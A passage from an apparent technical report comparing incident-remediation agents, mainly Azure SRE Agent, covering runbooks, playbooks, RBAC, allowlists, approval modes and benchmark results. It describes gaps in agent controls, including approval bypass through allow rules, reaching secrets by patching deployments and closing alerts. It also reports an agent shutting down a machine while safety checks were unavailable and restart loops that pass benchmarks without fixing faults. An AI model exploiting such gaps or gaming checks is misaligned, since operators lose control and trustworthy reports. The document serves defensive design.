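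One case shows why access to code matters. An alert showed that the agent's own prompt cache, which saves the cost of processing repeated text, was working less often. For one model, the share of text served from the cache had fallen from about 70% to 48% in a week. The agent compared the drop with the deployment history and traced it to a code change that had reordered the prompt, a cause it could not have found from the metrics alone.

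sanchitmehta concedes that models invent table names, guess at columns and send queries to the wrong cluster. Teams had supplied prewritten log queries for exactly this reason. Microsoft's answer was to let the agent read the code that produces the logs, so that it could look the names up. The familiarity argument therefore covers `az` and kubectl much better than it covers a company's own data.

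For many internal teams, the agent could investigate and mitigate about half of all incidents on its own. But it did best on incident types for which engineers had prepared response plans, specialised agents and log queries. sanchitmehta criticises the scores for measuring the engineers' preparation more than the agent's reasoning. That is fair, but the results also show that preparation works well for incidents a team can foresee, so they support the catalogue design at least as much as they support free command generation.

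The follow-up also reports that engineers could review about 50 poorly scored investigations a week, while the agent was handling 10,000. After a review, they might tighten a prompt, correct a tool's schema or add a guardrail. Wide tools remove much of this maintenance because other people maintain `az` and kubectl. The agent's notes still need upkeep, because they go stale when a service changes and two investigations can leave contradictory advice in the same file. Microsoft has no general solution to this yet.

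The agent submits code fixes as pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can inspect before they take effect. Each day, it also groups the past day's errors from calls to language models, finds their causes and proposes fixes, which engineers review by hand. Those errors fell by more than 80% in two weeks.

Microsoft also limits the agent's authority over live systems. Shamir_AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, describes role-based access, human approval, and specialised agents still used for well-defined incidents. He reports that the agent autonomously handled more than 35,000 incidents inside Microsoft in nine months, or about 900 a week. This figure is hard to compare with the 10,000 weekly investigations, because those may include outside customers and use probably grew over the nine months. Still, the agent appears to investigate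 far more often than it completes a repair alone.

### Scripts and playbooks

An agent can also write a complete script before anything runs. *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks assisted repair by level of automation, from answering an engineer's questions and suggesting solutions, to recommending commands and writing scripts, to running the scripts automatically.

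A reviewer can read a script from beginning to end, which is impossible in the command loop because the model has not yet written the later commands. But the model has to write the script's later steps before seeing the results of the earlier ones, so it can only allow for different results by writing conditions into the script.

Much of the research uses Ansible, an open-source automation system. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains that Ansible runs on one machine, the controller, which connects to other machines and sends them commands. An Ansible program is called a playbook. This invented one would repair `checkout`:

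```
- name: Restore the memory limit on checkout
  hosts: localhost
  tasks:
    - name: Read the current limit
      command: kubectl get deployment checkout --namespace=shop
        -o jsonpath={.spec.template.spec.containers[0].resources.limits.memory}
      register: limit

    - name: Raise the limit if it is still 256Mi
      command: kubectl set resources deployment/checkout
        --namespace=shop -c=checkout --limits=memory=512Mi
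      when: limit.stdout == "256Mi"

    - name: Wait for the new pods
      command: kubectl rollout status deployment/checkout
        --namespace=shop --timeout=10m
```

The `when` line makes the playbook skip the change if an engineer has already corrected the limit. Even a reader who does not know Ansible can follow the plan.

In *E2E-REME*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue that playbooks are more structured, readable and reusable than shell scripts. Their sample playbook measures processor load, scales a service to four pods if the load exceeds 80%, and notifies a monitoring system. But all three tasks are shell commands under plain-English headings, so a reviewer still has to understand the commands. For example, the second task's heading, "Scale service if CPU > 80%", doesn't mention the four-pod target. If `checkout` had 12 pods and high load, the command would remove eight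 of them.

Bilal and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did administrative work or repairs in controlled settings. Cao and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 150 Linux administration tasks inside a sandbox. Sarda, Namrud and colleagues (2024) had models write Ansible playbooks to repair faults in microservices (small programs that together make up an application), and report 95.45% functional correctness in *Leveraging Large Language Models for the Auto-remediation of Microservice Applications*. Their related dataset, KubePlaybook, contains 130 written prompts for such playbooks, and the resulting code reached 98.86% accuracy after manual testing.

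These high scores depend on people having already decided what to do. *MicroRemed* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) points out that experienced engineers wrote the instructions in this earlier work, and the model only turned them into code.

The MicroRemed benchmark removes those instructions. It starts a real microservice application, introduces one or more of seven kinds of fault, such as processor overload or a configuration error, and gives the model a report naming the failed service and the type of fault. The model writes a playbook, a program runs it, and another program checks whether the fault is gone.

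Qwen3-Plus, the best of the nine general models, repaired about 30% of the faults when it wrote the playbook in a single attempt. It repaired 39% when it could query the system first and retry once after a failure. No model reached 50% in any of the three applications, even on the easy cases.

The studies used different faults, models and scoring, so the gap between 95% and 39% is only a rough comparison. It still suggests that choosing a repair is much harder than writing one down, even when the model is told which service failed and how. The nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

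The benchmark also misses side effects. If the injected fault overloaded one service's processor, the checking program looks only at that service's processor load, so a playbook that fixed the overload by breaking another service would still count as a success.

In a later test with Qwen3-Plus, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the second try lowered performance by 5.5 percentage points on average, while removing the queries beforehand lowered it by only 1.7. Information from a failed repair helped the model more than the initial queries did. Failed repairs are acceptable in a testbed, but in production each one would be a wrong change to a live service.

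The same paper shows how much practice helps. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in stages. These are its success rates on Online Boutique, one of the three test applications:

| Training completed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| Imitating a stronger model's successful repairs | 34.8% | 24.5% | 22.5% |
| Trial and error on simulated faults | 87.0% | 85.7% | 69.6% |
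| Learning from engineers' corrections | 95.7% | 89.8% | 78.8% |

Most of the improvement came from trial and error. The model practised on faults from MicroRemed, which is also the test, so its final scores may not carry over to other kinds of fault. Even so, a small model with practice did far better than larger models that had only general knowledge of the tools. This weakens the familiarity argument, at least for repairs, because knowing the commands from general training was not enough.

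During trial and error, each attempt earned a reward of

R = 1 · success + 0.1 · structure + 0.1 · execution + 0.5 · brevity − 2 · unsafe

where "success" and "unsafe" are either 0 or 1, and the other terms score how well-formed the playbook was, how cleanly it ran and how concisely the model reasoned. If those three terms also have a maximum of 1, the positive terms add up to at most 1.7. An unsafe playbook therefore always earns a negative reward, even when it repairs the service. The penalty makes the model less likely to write such playbooks, but it applies only during training, so blocking one during a real incident requires a separate check.

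## What can allowlists and permissions control?

An agent's command may go through up to five checks before it changes a service. A program running alongside the agent applies the tool allowlist and any rules on the command's text. The cluster or cloud provider then applies role permissions, policies on the resulting object, and resource locks. The table lists the checks in that order.

| Check | What it examines | What it can refuse | What it leaves open |
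|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | The name of the tool the agent calls | Any tool not on the list | What a general tool such as `run_command` will do |
| Command-text rule | The wording of the command | Wording that matches a forbidden pattern, or no permitted one | What the command will do to the service in its present state |
| Role permissions | The agent's identity, and the operation, resource and namespace in its request | Operations that nobody has granted to that identity | Whether the new values are sensible |
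| Object policy | The object as it would be after the change | Objects that break a written rule, such as "at least nine pods" | Harm that the rule's author did not foresee |
| Resource lock | The target, and whether the request would alter or delete it | Changes to a locked target, whoever asks | Whether this particular change is needed |

If the agent's only tool is `run_command`, the tool allowlist allows the command that raises the memory limit on `checkout` to 512 MiB, along with any other command the agent might write. A text rule that permits `kubectl set resources *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, also allows this command. But the same rule would accept a limit of 5 MiB, under which no new container could start.

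kubectl then translates the command into a request to patch the deployment `checkout` in the namespace `shop`. From here on, the wording of the command no longer matters, because a script or a person asking for the same change would send much the same request. Kubernetes checks whether the agent's identity may make it, works out what the deployment would look like afterwards, tests that against any policies, and only then stores it.

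### Sorting commands into reads and writes

Most rules on commands start by separating read commands from write commands. Azure SRE Agent has a different tool for each, so an administrator can set one rule for a class of commands instead of listing hundreds of them. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* lists `RunKubectlReadCommand` and `RunKubectlWriteCommand`, and a similar pair for `az`.

Sorting commands into read and write tools can be too strict. A post on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog describes a query that only retrieves spending figures but has to go through the write tool because it uses HTTP POST, a type of web request that programs often use to submit changes. A team that wants cost reports without constant approval requests may be tempted to permit the whole write tool.

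A read-only rule can also be too lenient. AWS classifies retrieving a stored password as a read operation. Retrieving the password changes nothing in the account, but anyone who sees the output can use it.

### Allowlists and denylists

A denylist forbids the commands or tools on it and permits everything else, which is the reverse of an allowlist. The difference matters most for commands that nobody has thought about. When a cloud provider adds a command, an agent with a denylist can use it immediately, while an agent with an allowlist cannot use it until someone approves it and may miss evidence in the meantime.

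Mistakes in an allowlist are also easier to find than mistakes in a list of forbidden commands. If the shop forgets to allow a useful command, the agent's log shows a refusal the first time the agent tries it, but the shop may not notice that it forgot to forbid a harmful command until the agent runs it and causes damage.

One compromise is to allow many read commands and few write commands, but even the reads need to be chosen carefully. Microsoft's sample policy, for example, permits `kubectl get *` without approval, which covers `kubectl get secrets` as well as `kubectl get pods`.

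Denylists remain popular because they are short, rarely block legitimate work, and catch honest mistakes. But text-based denylists and allowlists can both be circumvented, and Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* calls its sample list of forbidden patterns a heuristic, "not a security boundary". It recommends tool access policies and approval settings when enforcement must be reliable. However, a tool access policy can itself be a text pattern, such as `az * delete *`. A policy that denies a whole tool is harder to circumvent because it does not depend on how the agent words a command.

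### A minimal Kubernetes role

Kubernetes controls permissions with role-based access control (RBAC), which describes a request by its verb, resource and namespace. The verb is an operation such as get, list, create, patch or delete, and the resource is a type of object, such as pods or deployments. A role lists permitted combinations, and a binding gives the role to an identity. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that a cluster role can apply beyond one namespace, for example to nodes or to the pods in every namespace.

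RBAC has no deny rules. An identity can do only what some role grants it, so the whole system works as an allowlist. This invented role would be enough for the checkout incident:

```
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: checkout-repair
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
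  resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["patch"]
```

The first two rules let the agent inspect pods, logs and deployments in `shop`. They also let it read replica sets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores a deployment's earlier revisions, so it can compare revisions. The last rule lets it patch only the `checkout` deployment, which is enough for both the rollback and the new memory limit. Kubernetes would reject any other change, including `kubectl delete namespace shop`.

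Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, a guide for Google's managed version of Kubernetes, recommends least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs. It also advises against relying on Kubernetes' default roles. Least privilege is harder to apply to a remediation agent than to most programs, because nobody knows what the next incident will require. The role above would not help if `cart` failed. The shop can add deployments to the role one at a time as it comes to trust the agent, or grant the agent extra permissions temporarily during an incident.

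### Why a verb says little about the effect

An RBAC verb describes what a request does to a stored object. The consequences for the shop can be very different under the same verb:

| Action | Verb | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one `checkout` pod | delete | The deployment's controller starts a replacement |
| Delete the storage claim of the orders database | delete | The cluster may erase the disk and every order on it |
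| Read the payment provider's access key | get | Nothing changes, but the key is now in the agent's context and perhaps its logs |
| Raise the memory limit on `checkout` to 512 MiB | patch | Payments recover |
| Set the number of `checkout` pods to zero | patch | Payments stop |

A storage claim is an application's request for disk space. A setting called the reclaim policy determines whether deleting the claim also destroys the data. The usual default for disks that Kubernetes created automatically is to delete them too.

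A careful role can deal with some of this by allowing the agent to delete pods but not storage claims, and by leaving out secrets, the objects where Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that the verbs list and watch reveal the contents of secrets just as get does, so the role has to omit all three for secrets.

No role can allow one patch and block the other, because both have the same verb, resource, namespace and deployment name. Anyone who can patch a deployment can also change which program its pods run and which of the namespace's secrets that program receives. The `checkout-repair` role therefore keeps the agent from reading secrets directly, but the agent could still reach them by patching the deployment.

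### Checking the resulting object

Kubernetes can test the changed object itself, in a step called admission control. An administrator could attach these two rules to `checkout`:

```
object.spec.replicas >= 9

object.spec.template.spec.containers.all(c,
  quantity(c.resources.limits.memory).isGreaterThan(quantity("256Mi")))
```

The first rule requires at least nine pods, and the second requires every container's memory limit to be above 256 MiB. Kubernetes would accept the repair and reject the patch that sets the number of pods to zero. The rules resemble the range checks on a runbook's parameters, but they apply to every request to the cluster, whichever tool sent it.

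They would also catch the mistaken second rollback of `checkout`, because it produces a deployment with a limit of 256 MiB. A text rule or RBAC would miss it, since both rollbacks use the same command and permission.

The second rule would have blocked the faulty release if it had existed then. But someone has to know that 256 MiB is too little to write that rule, and the shop learned this from the incident. A fixed rule may also block a correct action. If criminals were testing stolen cards on the payment page, an engineer might want to scale `checkout` to zero, and the first rule would block that.

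A resource lock is a simpler control. In Azure, an administrator can lock a resource against deletion or any change, even by people whose roles would otherwise permit it. This suits a database server that nobody should reconfigure during an outage, as long as someone other than the agent can remove the lock when the server itself needs repair. The agent's role must therefore exclude permission to remove locks. Azure's locks cover only management operations, so a lock on a database server protects the server's settings but does not stop a query from deleting rows.

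### What has to rest on credentials

In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineer Sanchit Mehta (sanchitmehta in the earlier accounts of Azure SRE Agent) argues that a control is unreliable if the agent can inspect or influence it. Microsoft originally kept Azure SRE Agent's control program, credentials and model-written code on the same machine. It now runs the model's code in a separate small virtual machine for each agent and enforces the rules from outside it.

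The credentials also stay outside the virtual machine, so the agent can use them but cannot copy them. `az` and `kubectl` receive only placeholders, which are useless by themselves and work only once. A proxy at the edge of the virtual machine replaces each placeholder with a real, short-lived credential after checking that the request matches the current tool call and the approved destination and operation.

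The online shop should deny the agent's identity permission for anything the agent must never do, including deleting stored data, reading secrets, changing permissions and acting in another team's namespace. If only a text rule protects the orders database, the shop should expect to lose the database eventually. Text rules can still save time by stopping careless commands early and identifying commands that need a person's approval.

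An agent can have permission to take an action that is unwise in the circumstances. Mehta describes an agent that shut down a virtual machine using valid permissions and a valid command, although some of the required safety checks had become unavailable. He argues that no policy can classify a restart or shutdown from the command alone, because the same command may be routine on a test machine and disastrous on one that other services depend on.

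Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and holds risky actions for review. These seem like the right things to score, but the guard will need a reliable record of which machines matter and which checks ran. Mehta calls the guard the least settled part of the design and reports no results from it.

### Azure SRE Agent's documented rules

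According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, Azure SRE Agent can run any `az` command its identity has permission to run, within a few fixed limits. Read commands run immediately. Write commands wait for approval in Review mode and run without it in Autonomous mode. The agent never executes `delete` or `remove` commands and sends the user to the Azure portal instead. It also refuses every `az keyvault` command, because Key Vault stores customers' passwords and keys. It checks for locks before changing a resource, and a ReadOnly lock blocks the change in either mode.

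Microsoft describes these limits for `az`. Its sample tool policy also includes an explicit rule against `kubectl delete`, which is worth copying for teams that run their services on Kubernetes. The agent's terminal and Python tools are unavailable until someone enables them, according to Microsoft's introduction to the "Deep Context" feature.

Microsoft's *Run Modes* lists Review as the default for a new agent but Autonomous as the default for an incident response plan, the agent's instructions for handling incoming alerts. The plan's setting takes precedence, so an administrator who sees "Review" on the agent's main settings page might unknowingly create a response plan that lets the agent change live systems without asking.

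Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents. It suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode only for the patterns that people always approve. Mehta, however, describes human approval of every change as Microsoft's current production rule. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's count of incidents the agent handled autonomously, unless many of them needed no change to a live system.

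Customers can add their own rules, each of which denies a tool or command, allows it, or requires the agent to ask. Microsoft applies them in this order:

1. If a deny rule matches, the agent cannot run the command.
2. Otherwise, if an allow rule matches, the command runs immediately, even in Review mode.
3. Otherwise, if an ask rule matches, the agent waits for approval in Review mode and proceeds in Autonomous mode.
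4. If no rule matches, the agent follows its default settings.

Only administrators can create deny and ask rules, but any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation. An allow rule takes priority over an ask rule, so a user not authorized to approve a write command can apparently exempt it from approval in advance. To prevent this, an administrator needs a deny rule. Administrators can also write scripts, called hooks, that examine each call before it runs. A hook can override even a deny rule, and Azure logs each override.

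The agent acts through a managed identity, an Azure account created for it. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two levels of access. A Reader agent can view resources and query logs, while a Privileged agent can also change resources of the types it finds in the resource groups it manages.

Even a Reader agent has one role with write access, Monitoring Contributor, which applies across the whole subscription (the account under which a customer groups and pays for resources). Microsoft's *Diagnose with Azure Observability* explains that the agent needs this role to acknowledge and close alerts, but the role also allows changes to monitoring settings. A nominally read-only agent could therefore close an alert that would have notified engineers of an outage.

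### Lending the agent permissions

When a Reader agent tries to restart an application, Azure blocks the command because the agent's identity lacks the permission. The agent then explains the error and shows a "Grant permissions" button instead of the usual "Approve action". If an administrator clicks it, the agent reruns the command with the administrator's credentials, and the result records whose credentials it used. The command still fails if the administrator also lacks the permission (Microsoft).

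Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can lend permissions or approve actions. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* notes that the portal may let other users click a button, but the server rejects the operation.

This arrangement eases the problem with least privilege, because the agent can hold few permissions and still carry out a repair that nobody planned for. But administrators lend the agent their own permissions, which usually cover much more than one restart. The example scope in Microsoft's documentation is `management.azure.com`, the interface for managing Azure resources in general.

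In a "deep investigation", Microsoft lets the agent reuse the administrator's token, an encrypted proof of identity, for every operation until the task ends, when the agent returns to its own identity. An administrator who agrees to one restart may therefore be lending permissions for steps the agent has not yet proposed. Review mode should still stop each new write command for approval, but a response plan in Autonomous mode would not.

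### The AWS and Google Cloud interfaces

AWS and Google Cloud let agents run commands through MCP servers, which are programs that give a language model tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The AWS API MCP Server, which customers install themselves, has a `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY` setting that restricts the agent to read operations. The setting is off by default, and AWS states that permissions in its identity and access management (IAM) system "remain the primary security control".

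The server's own checks have had gaps. AWS says the server's limit on which local files a command may use applies only to file paths written directly in the command. The AWS security bulletin *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) disclosed that the server could keep running after a failed start-up without enforcing the customer's optional command policy. In either case, the IAM permissions would still have limited what the agent could do in the AWS account.

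AWS also runs MCP servers for its customers. They act with the user's IAM credentials (AWS) and label each request as having come through such a server (AWS). Administrators can write permission rules that apply only to labelled requests. AWS's examples include a rule that denies every such request and another that lets agents read stored files but not delete them. The second rule lets an engineer keep permission to delete files without giving it to the agent, but only if the agent has no other way to use the engineer's credentials.

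Google's remote tool, `run_gcloud_command`, has no read-only restriction. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* warns that it can create, change or delete resources, and gives deleting a virtual machine as an example. The tool's description lists groups of commands the agent must not use, such as those for billing and authentication, but this denylist does not cover deletion in general.

Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* provides a policy that denies agents every tool not marked as read-only. Because the policy depends on the tool's label, it presumably blocks every `run_gcloud_command` call, even one that only lists machines. A team that wants to allow such calls can keep the tool and limit the permissions of the identity it runs under. *Google Cloud MCP*, a guide to the version that customers run themselves, recommends doing this with a service account (an identity for programs)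 that has a limited role.

Azure SRE Agent can now also investigate in both of these clouds. Its Google Cloud connection starts with read access, and an administrator can switch it to write access. Microsoft notes that the switch adds no permissions in Google Cloud, so an identity with only read permissions there still cannot change anything.

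## Which design can diagnose and fix more incidents?

An agent that writes its own read-only commands can probably diagnose more incidents than one limited to vetted runbooks, because it can look for evidence nobody expected it to need. Its advantage in repair is smaller and less certain, because a handful of standard repairs resolve a large share of real incidents, and an agent that attempts nearly everything also gets more of its attempts wrong.

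Nobody seems to have tested the same agent on the same incidents, once with a runbook catalogue and once with a shell, so the answer has to come from studies that each measure part of the comparison.

### Diagnosis and repair

Diagnosing the checkout incident required checking the state of the pods, the last two revisions and last week's memory use, but a single command repaired it. Repair is often simpler than diagnosis because many causes lead to the same repair. For example, a rollback ends an incident whether the last release introduced a bad setting, a bug or a faulty library.

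An agent can therefore sometimes fix an incident without fully diagnosing it. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers responded to incidents, describes a configuration change that turned on new code, which sent a service more traffic than it had capacity for. The engineers ended the incident by adding capacity. An agent that detected the overload could have chosen the same repair without finding the configuration change.

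An agent can also diagnose an incident that it can't fix. If the shop's payment provider is down, the agent may learn this from a single query, but no command in the shop's cluster will bring the provider back.

### The share of incidents resolved

Let fᵢ be the share of incidents that belong to type i, and sᵢ the share of those that the agent resolves. The share of all incidents it resolves is

R = Σᵢ fᵢ · sᵢ

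To resolve an incident, the agent has to attempt a repair and the repair has to work. So sᵢ = aᵢ · pᵢ, where aᵢ is the share of type i incidents that the agent attempts and pᵢ is the success rate of those attempts. The share of incidents in which it acts wrongly is

W = Σᵢ fᵢ · aᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

The remaining incidents go to people before the agent has changed anything.

In an invented example, a catalogue covers 60% of a company's incidents, and the agent using it is right 90% of the time. A second agent writes its own commands, attempts 95% of incidents and is right 65% of the time.

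| | Catalogue | Free commands |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 54% | about 62% |
| Wrong action | 6% | about 33% |
| Handed to people without a change | 40% | 5% |

Over 1,000 incidents, free commands would resolve about 78 more than the catalogue and produce about 273 more wrong actions, or 3.5 extra wrong actions for each extra incident resolved. If every resolved incident saves an hour of work, free commands save time overall only when the average wrong action adds less than 17 minutes of work. Some wrong actions, such as a restart that changes nothing, add less than that, but others add more.

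If free commands succeeded in fewer than about 57% of attempts, they would resolve fewer incidents than the catalogue despite attempting far more. At an 80% success rate, they would resolve 76% of incidents and act wrongly in 19%. Better models should therefore help the free design more than the catalogue, which already succeeds on most of the incidents it covers and can improve mainly by covering more.

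The averages also don't show where the advantage comes from. Suppose free commands are right 75% of the time on incidents the catalogue covers. To reach 65% overall, they must be right about 48% of the time on the rest. In that case, the catalogue does better on the incidents it covers, and free commands gain their whole lead on the others, where they are wrong slightly more often than right.

Published success rates are hard to compare because teams test their runbook catalogues on incidents that already have a runbook, and those are probably easier. For instance, StepFly's 94% success rate comes from incidents that each had the right guide.

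Production data can mislead about what helps an agent, as Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) show in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*. An earlier analysis of their agent's production runs had attributed a 19% improvement to reading reports of similar past incidents. But similar reports existed mainly for the kinds of incident the agent had already solved. When the team ran the same faults with and without the reports, the gain shrank to 3.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

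### What a small catalogue could cover

Studies of past incidents give rough values for the frequencies in the formula. The most useful is by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents*, who examined severe incidents in a large Microsoft service. Satarin (2023), in slides about the study, identifies the service as Microsoft Teams and gives this breakdown of 152 incidents:

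| How engineers ended the incident | Share |
|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% |
| Infrastructure change, such as scaling or moving traffic | 21.1% |
| External fix | 15.8% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% |
| Ad hoc fix | 11.8% |
| Code fix | 7.9% |
| None needed, because the problem was transient | 7.9% |

A catalogue limited to rollbacks and infrastructure changes could have covered at most 43.5% of these incidents. Adding narrow tools for changing settings might cover some of the configuration fixes and raise the maximum to about 57%. If the agent were right 90% of the time, as in the invented example, it would resolve between 39% and 51% of the incidents.

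Free commands would have had less room to improve on this than in the example. They would help most clearly with the ad hoc fixes, which by definition had no standard procedure. An agent with a shell might also manage configuration fixes that no existing tool covered. But a code fix needs a new release, and an external fix presumably depends on another team or company. Rollbacks, infrastructure changes, configuration fixes and ad hoc fixes together make up 68.5%, well short of 95%. An agent can still help with the rest by proposing code or filing a support request, as Azure SRE Agent did when it ran out of quota.

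The sample probably makes catalogues look worse than they are. It contains only severe incidents, and Microsoft already had tools that dealt with many simpler problems before they became incidents. It also leaves out about 35% of incidents because nobody had completed a report on them. On the other hand, "infrastructure change" is a broad label, and a team might need many runbooks to cover it.

Nearly 80% of all incidents in the study ended without a code or configuration fix, a figure obtained by subtracting those two categories from the total. A Microsoft blog post, however, applies the figure only to incidents caused by code or configuration bugs. According to Satarin's slides, engineers ended 47% of incidents caused by configuration bugs with a rollback and only 21% by correcting the configuration.

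Runbooks might also have shortened some repairs. In about 30% of the incidents, poor documentation, unclear procedures or manual deployment steps delayed the repair even after engineers knew the cause. A catalogue of runbooks addresses these delays directly, while an agent that can run any command addresses them only if it can work out the missing procedure.

The share of incidents resolved by each type of fix differs between services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that rollbacks ended 15.2% of incidents and configuration fixes another 13.0%. Those configuration fixes included raising a limit, such as a timeout, which ended 5.4% of all incidents. `checkout` needed this kind of repair, and one narrow tool per limit could perform it.

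*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 incidents in services that run AI models for customers. Engineers ended 44 of them (28%) by manually changing code or configuration. Restarts and moving traffic ended 21 (about 13%), and partly automatic procedures already existed for both. A catalogue of standard infrastructure actions would help much less there than at Teams, although the comparison is rough because the studies sort repairs into different categories.

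Any estimate from such categories is also an upper limit, because some repairs combine several steps. In *Failures and Fixes*, rollback was often only part of the response, and some repairs took hours or days. If the faulty version wrote bad data, a rollback won't repair it, so a catalogue with no runbook for repairing the data would only partly resolve the incident.

A small catalogue of runbooks may cover most repairs, even if diagnosis takes thousands of guides. *AutoTSG*, another Microsoft study, matched more than 4,000 troubleshooting guides to 17,000 incidents, or about four incidents per guide. But most of a troubleshooting guide concerns diagnosis, and 4,000 ways of finding a cause may lead to a few dozen kinds of repair.

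O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* argues for such a short list of standard repairs, which engineers should prepare in advance and use regularly. It also warns that not every repair suits every service. For instance, draining a location makes no sense if a product ties each user to a single location. The shop would have to count how many of its past incidents each repair could have ended.

Companies without enough incidents of their own may soon have better public data. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains incident reports from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub, and the repairs engineers made. The repairs are in free text, so someone would first have to sort them into types. The dataset also leaves out reports that do not explain the cause or the repair.

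### When no tool fits

KubeIntellect, a research system for managing Kubernetes, starts with a catalogue of tools and writes a new one when none matches a request. In *KubeIntellect*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini (2025) gave it 200 requests in ordinary language. The existing tools covered 123 (61.5%). For the other 77, a language model wrote a Python program, ran it in a sandbox and, if the test succeeded, added it to the catalogue.

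Tool generation succeeded for 63 of 77 requests (82%) and failed after three retries for the other 14. This raised the share of requests that the system could handle from 61.5% to 93%. The 93% figure fits 186 successes out of all 200 requests, although the abstract presents it as the success rate of tool generation.

The result shows how soon a catalogue can fail to cover what people request, even in everyday administration. It is weaker evidence about incidents, because a typical request was to list all pods and pick out those with errors, and the person making it already knew what they wanted. People also helped the agents, since 118 of the agents' responses led to a request for clarification or approval.

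A generated tool may also pass its test and still be wrong. The step that checks the test's output took about three milliseconds on average, which is too fast for a language model to have judged whether the tool did what the user meant. The step probably checked only the output's format, so a tool that listed the pods in the wrong namespace could pass.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini report correct answers for every request that existing tools covered, and call for a proper comparison of the cost and reliability of prebuilt tools and generated code. Their own comparison covers only speed. An existing tool ran in about a tenth of a second, while writing the code for a new one took more than eight seconds, a delay that hardly matters in an incident if the tool works.

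### What agents do with free kubectl access

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems. Every agent could run any kubectl command, so the benchmark shows how agents use that freedom but does not compare free commands with a catalogue.

The agents were Stratus, a research system built for repairing cloud services, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They diagnosed the fault correctly in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and repaired it in 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent, its language model and whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances. Newer models may do better.

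Between 60% and 72% of the agents' tool calls were kubectl read commands, and the agents ran about 19 to 28 of these before making their first change. Two commands, `kubectl get` and `kubectl logs`, accounted for around 87% of the reads, so a short list of read tools could cover most of their reads. The `get` tool would still have to retrieve many kinds of object, because a tool that returned only pods and deployments would miss a wrong value in a separate configuration object.

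The agents chose different repairs. Stratus most often used `kubectl patch`, which made up 39% to 41% of its write commands. Claude Code and Codex preferred to restart deployments with `kubectl rollout`, which made up 29% to 40% of theirs. Codex also often started temporary containers to test network connections from inside the cluster.

A catalogue could easily offer a restart, which needs only the name of a deployment. A patch is much harder to offer because it can change any field of an object, so a team would need a separate tool for each field it wanted the agent to change. In the checkout incident, a restart would have helped for only a few minutes, while a patch could have restored the memory limit.

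Restarts can also make agents look better than they are. Clark and colleagues note that a loop that only restarts pods can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark, because restarting clears the alert even though the defect remains. A runbook catalogue containing only that restart would therefore score 44% on those problems. SREGym is designed to prevent this by checking the state of the system as well as whether user requests succeed.

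Agents made many successful repairs without a correct diagnosis. Without added disturbances, Stratus with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired the fault in 78.5% of runs, but both diagnosed and repaired it in only 54.8%. In the remaining 23.7% of runs, the repair worked but the diagnosis failed the benchmark's test, though some of those diagnoses may have been partly right. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied a repair that usually works, and sometimes it saw that the fault persisted and tried something else.

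Stratus needed an average of 1.88 repair attempts when its diagnosis was correct and 3.82 when it was wrong. An agent with wide access to commands that modify the service can therefore make up for a poor diagnosis, but it makes more changes in the process.

Free access helped much less with unfamiliar faults. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems that Clark and colleagues took from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of those with new kinds of failure. In one new problem, a faulty disk intermittently returned errors to a database. Three agents each tried this problem three times, and none identified the disk as the cause in any run. They blamed the application's error handling, its connections or its workload, and never suggested the usual steps of checking the kernel log and the disk's health report.

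It is unclear how much a wider interface would have helped, since the agents did not propose the right checks. A runbook for storage errors would have listed them. A catalogue of runbooks can therefore help an agent diagnose known kinds of fault by telling it where to look, although it can also limit diagnosis. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says that Claude is excellent at reading logs and traces but still struggles to tell a cause from a coincidence. More read access gives a model more data, including more coincidences that it could mistake for causes.

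SREGym provides similar evidence. Every combination of agent and model diagnosed fewer faults when brief, unrelated problems occurred alongside the real fault. Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly and interpret later evidence as support for it.

### Do specialised query tools help?

SREGym comes close to a comparison of query tools, because Stratus and Claude Code both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stratus has custom tools for querying metrics, request traces and maps of which service depends on which, and they made up 15% to 17% of its calls. Claude Code had to find the monitoring systems and write its own web requests to them, which it did in only 2% to 3% of its calls. The results, with and without the added disturbances, were as follows:

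| | Stratus | Claude Code | Stratus, disturbed | Claude Code, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
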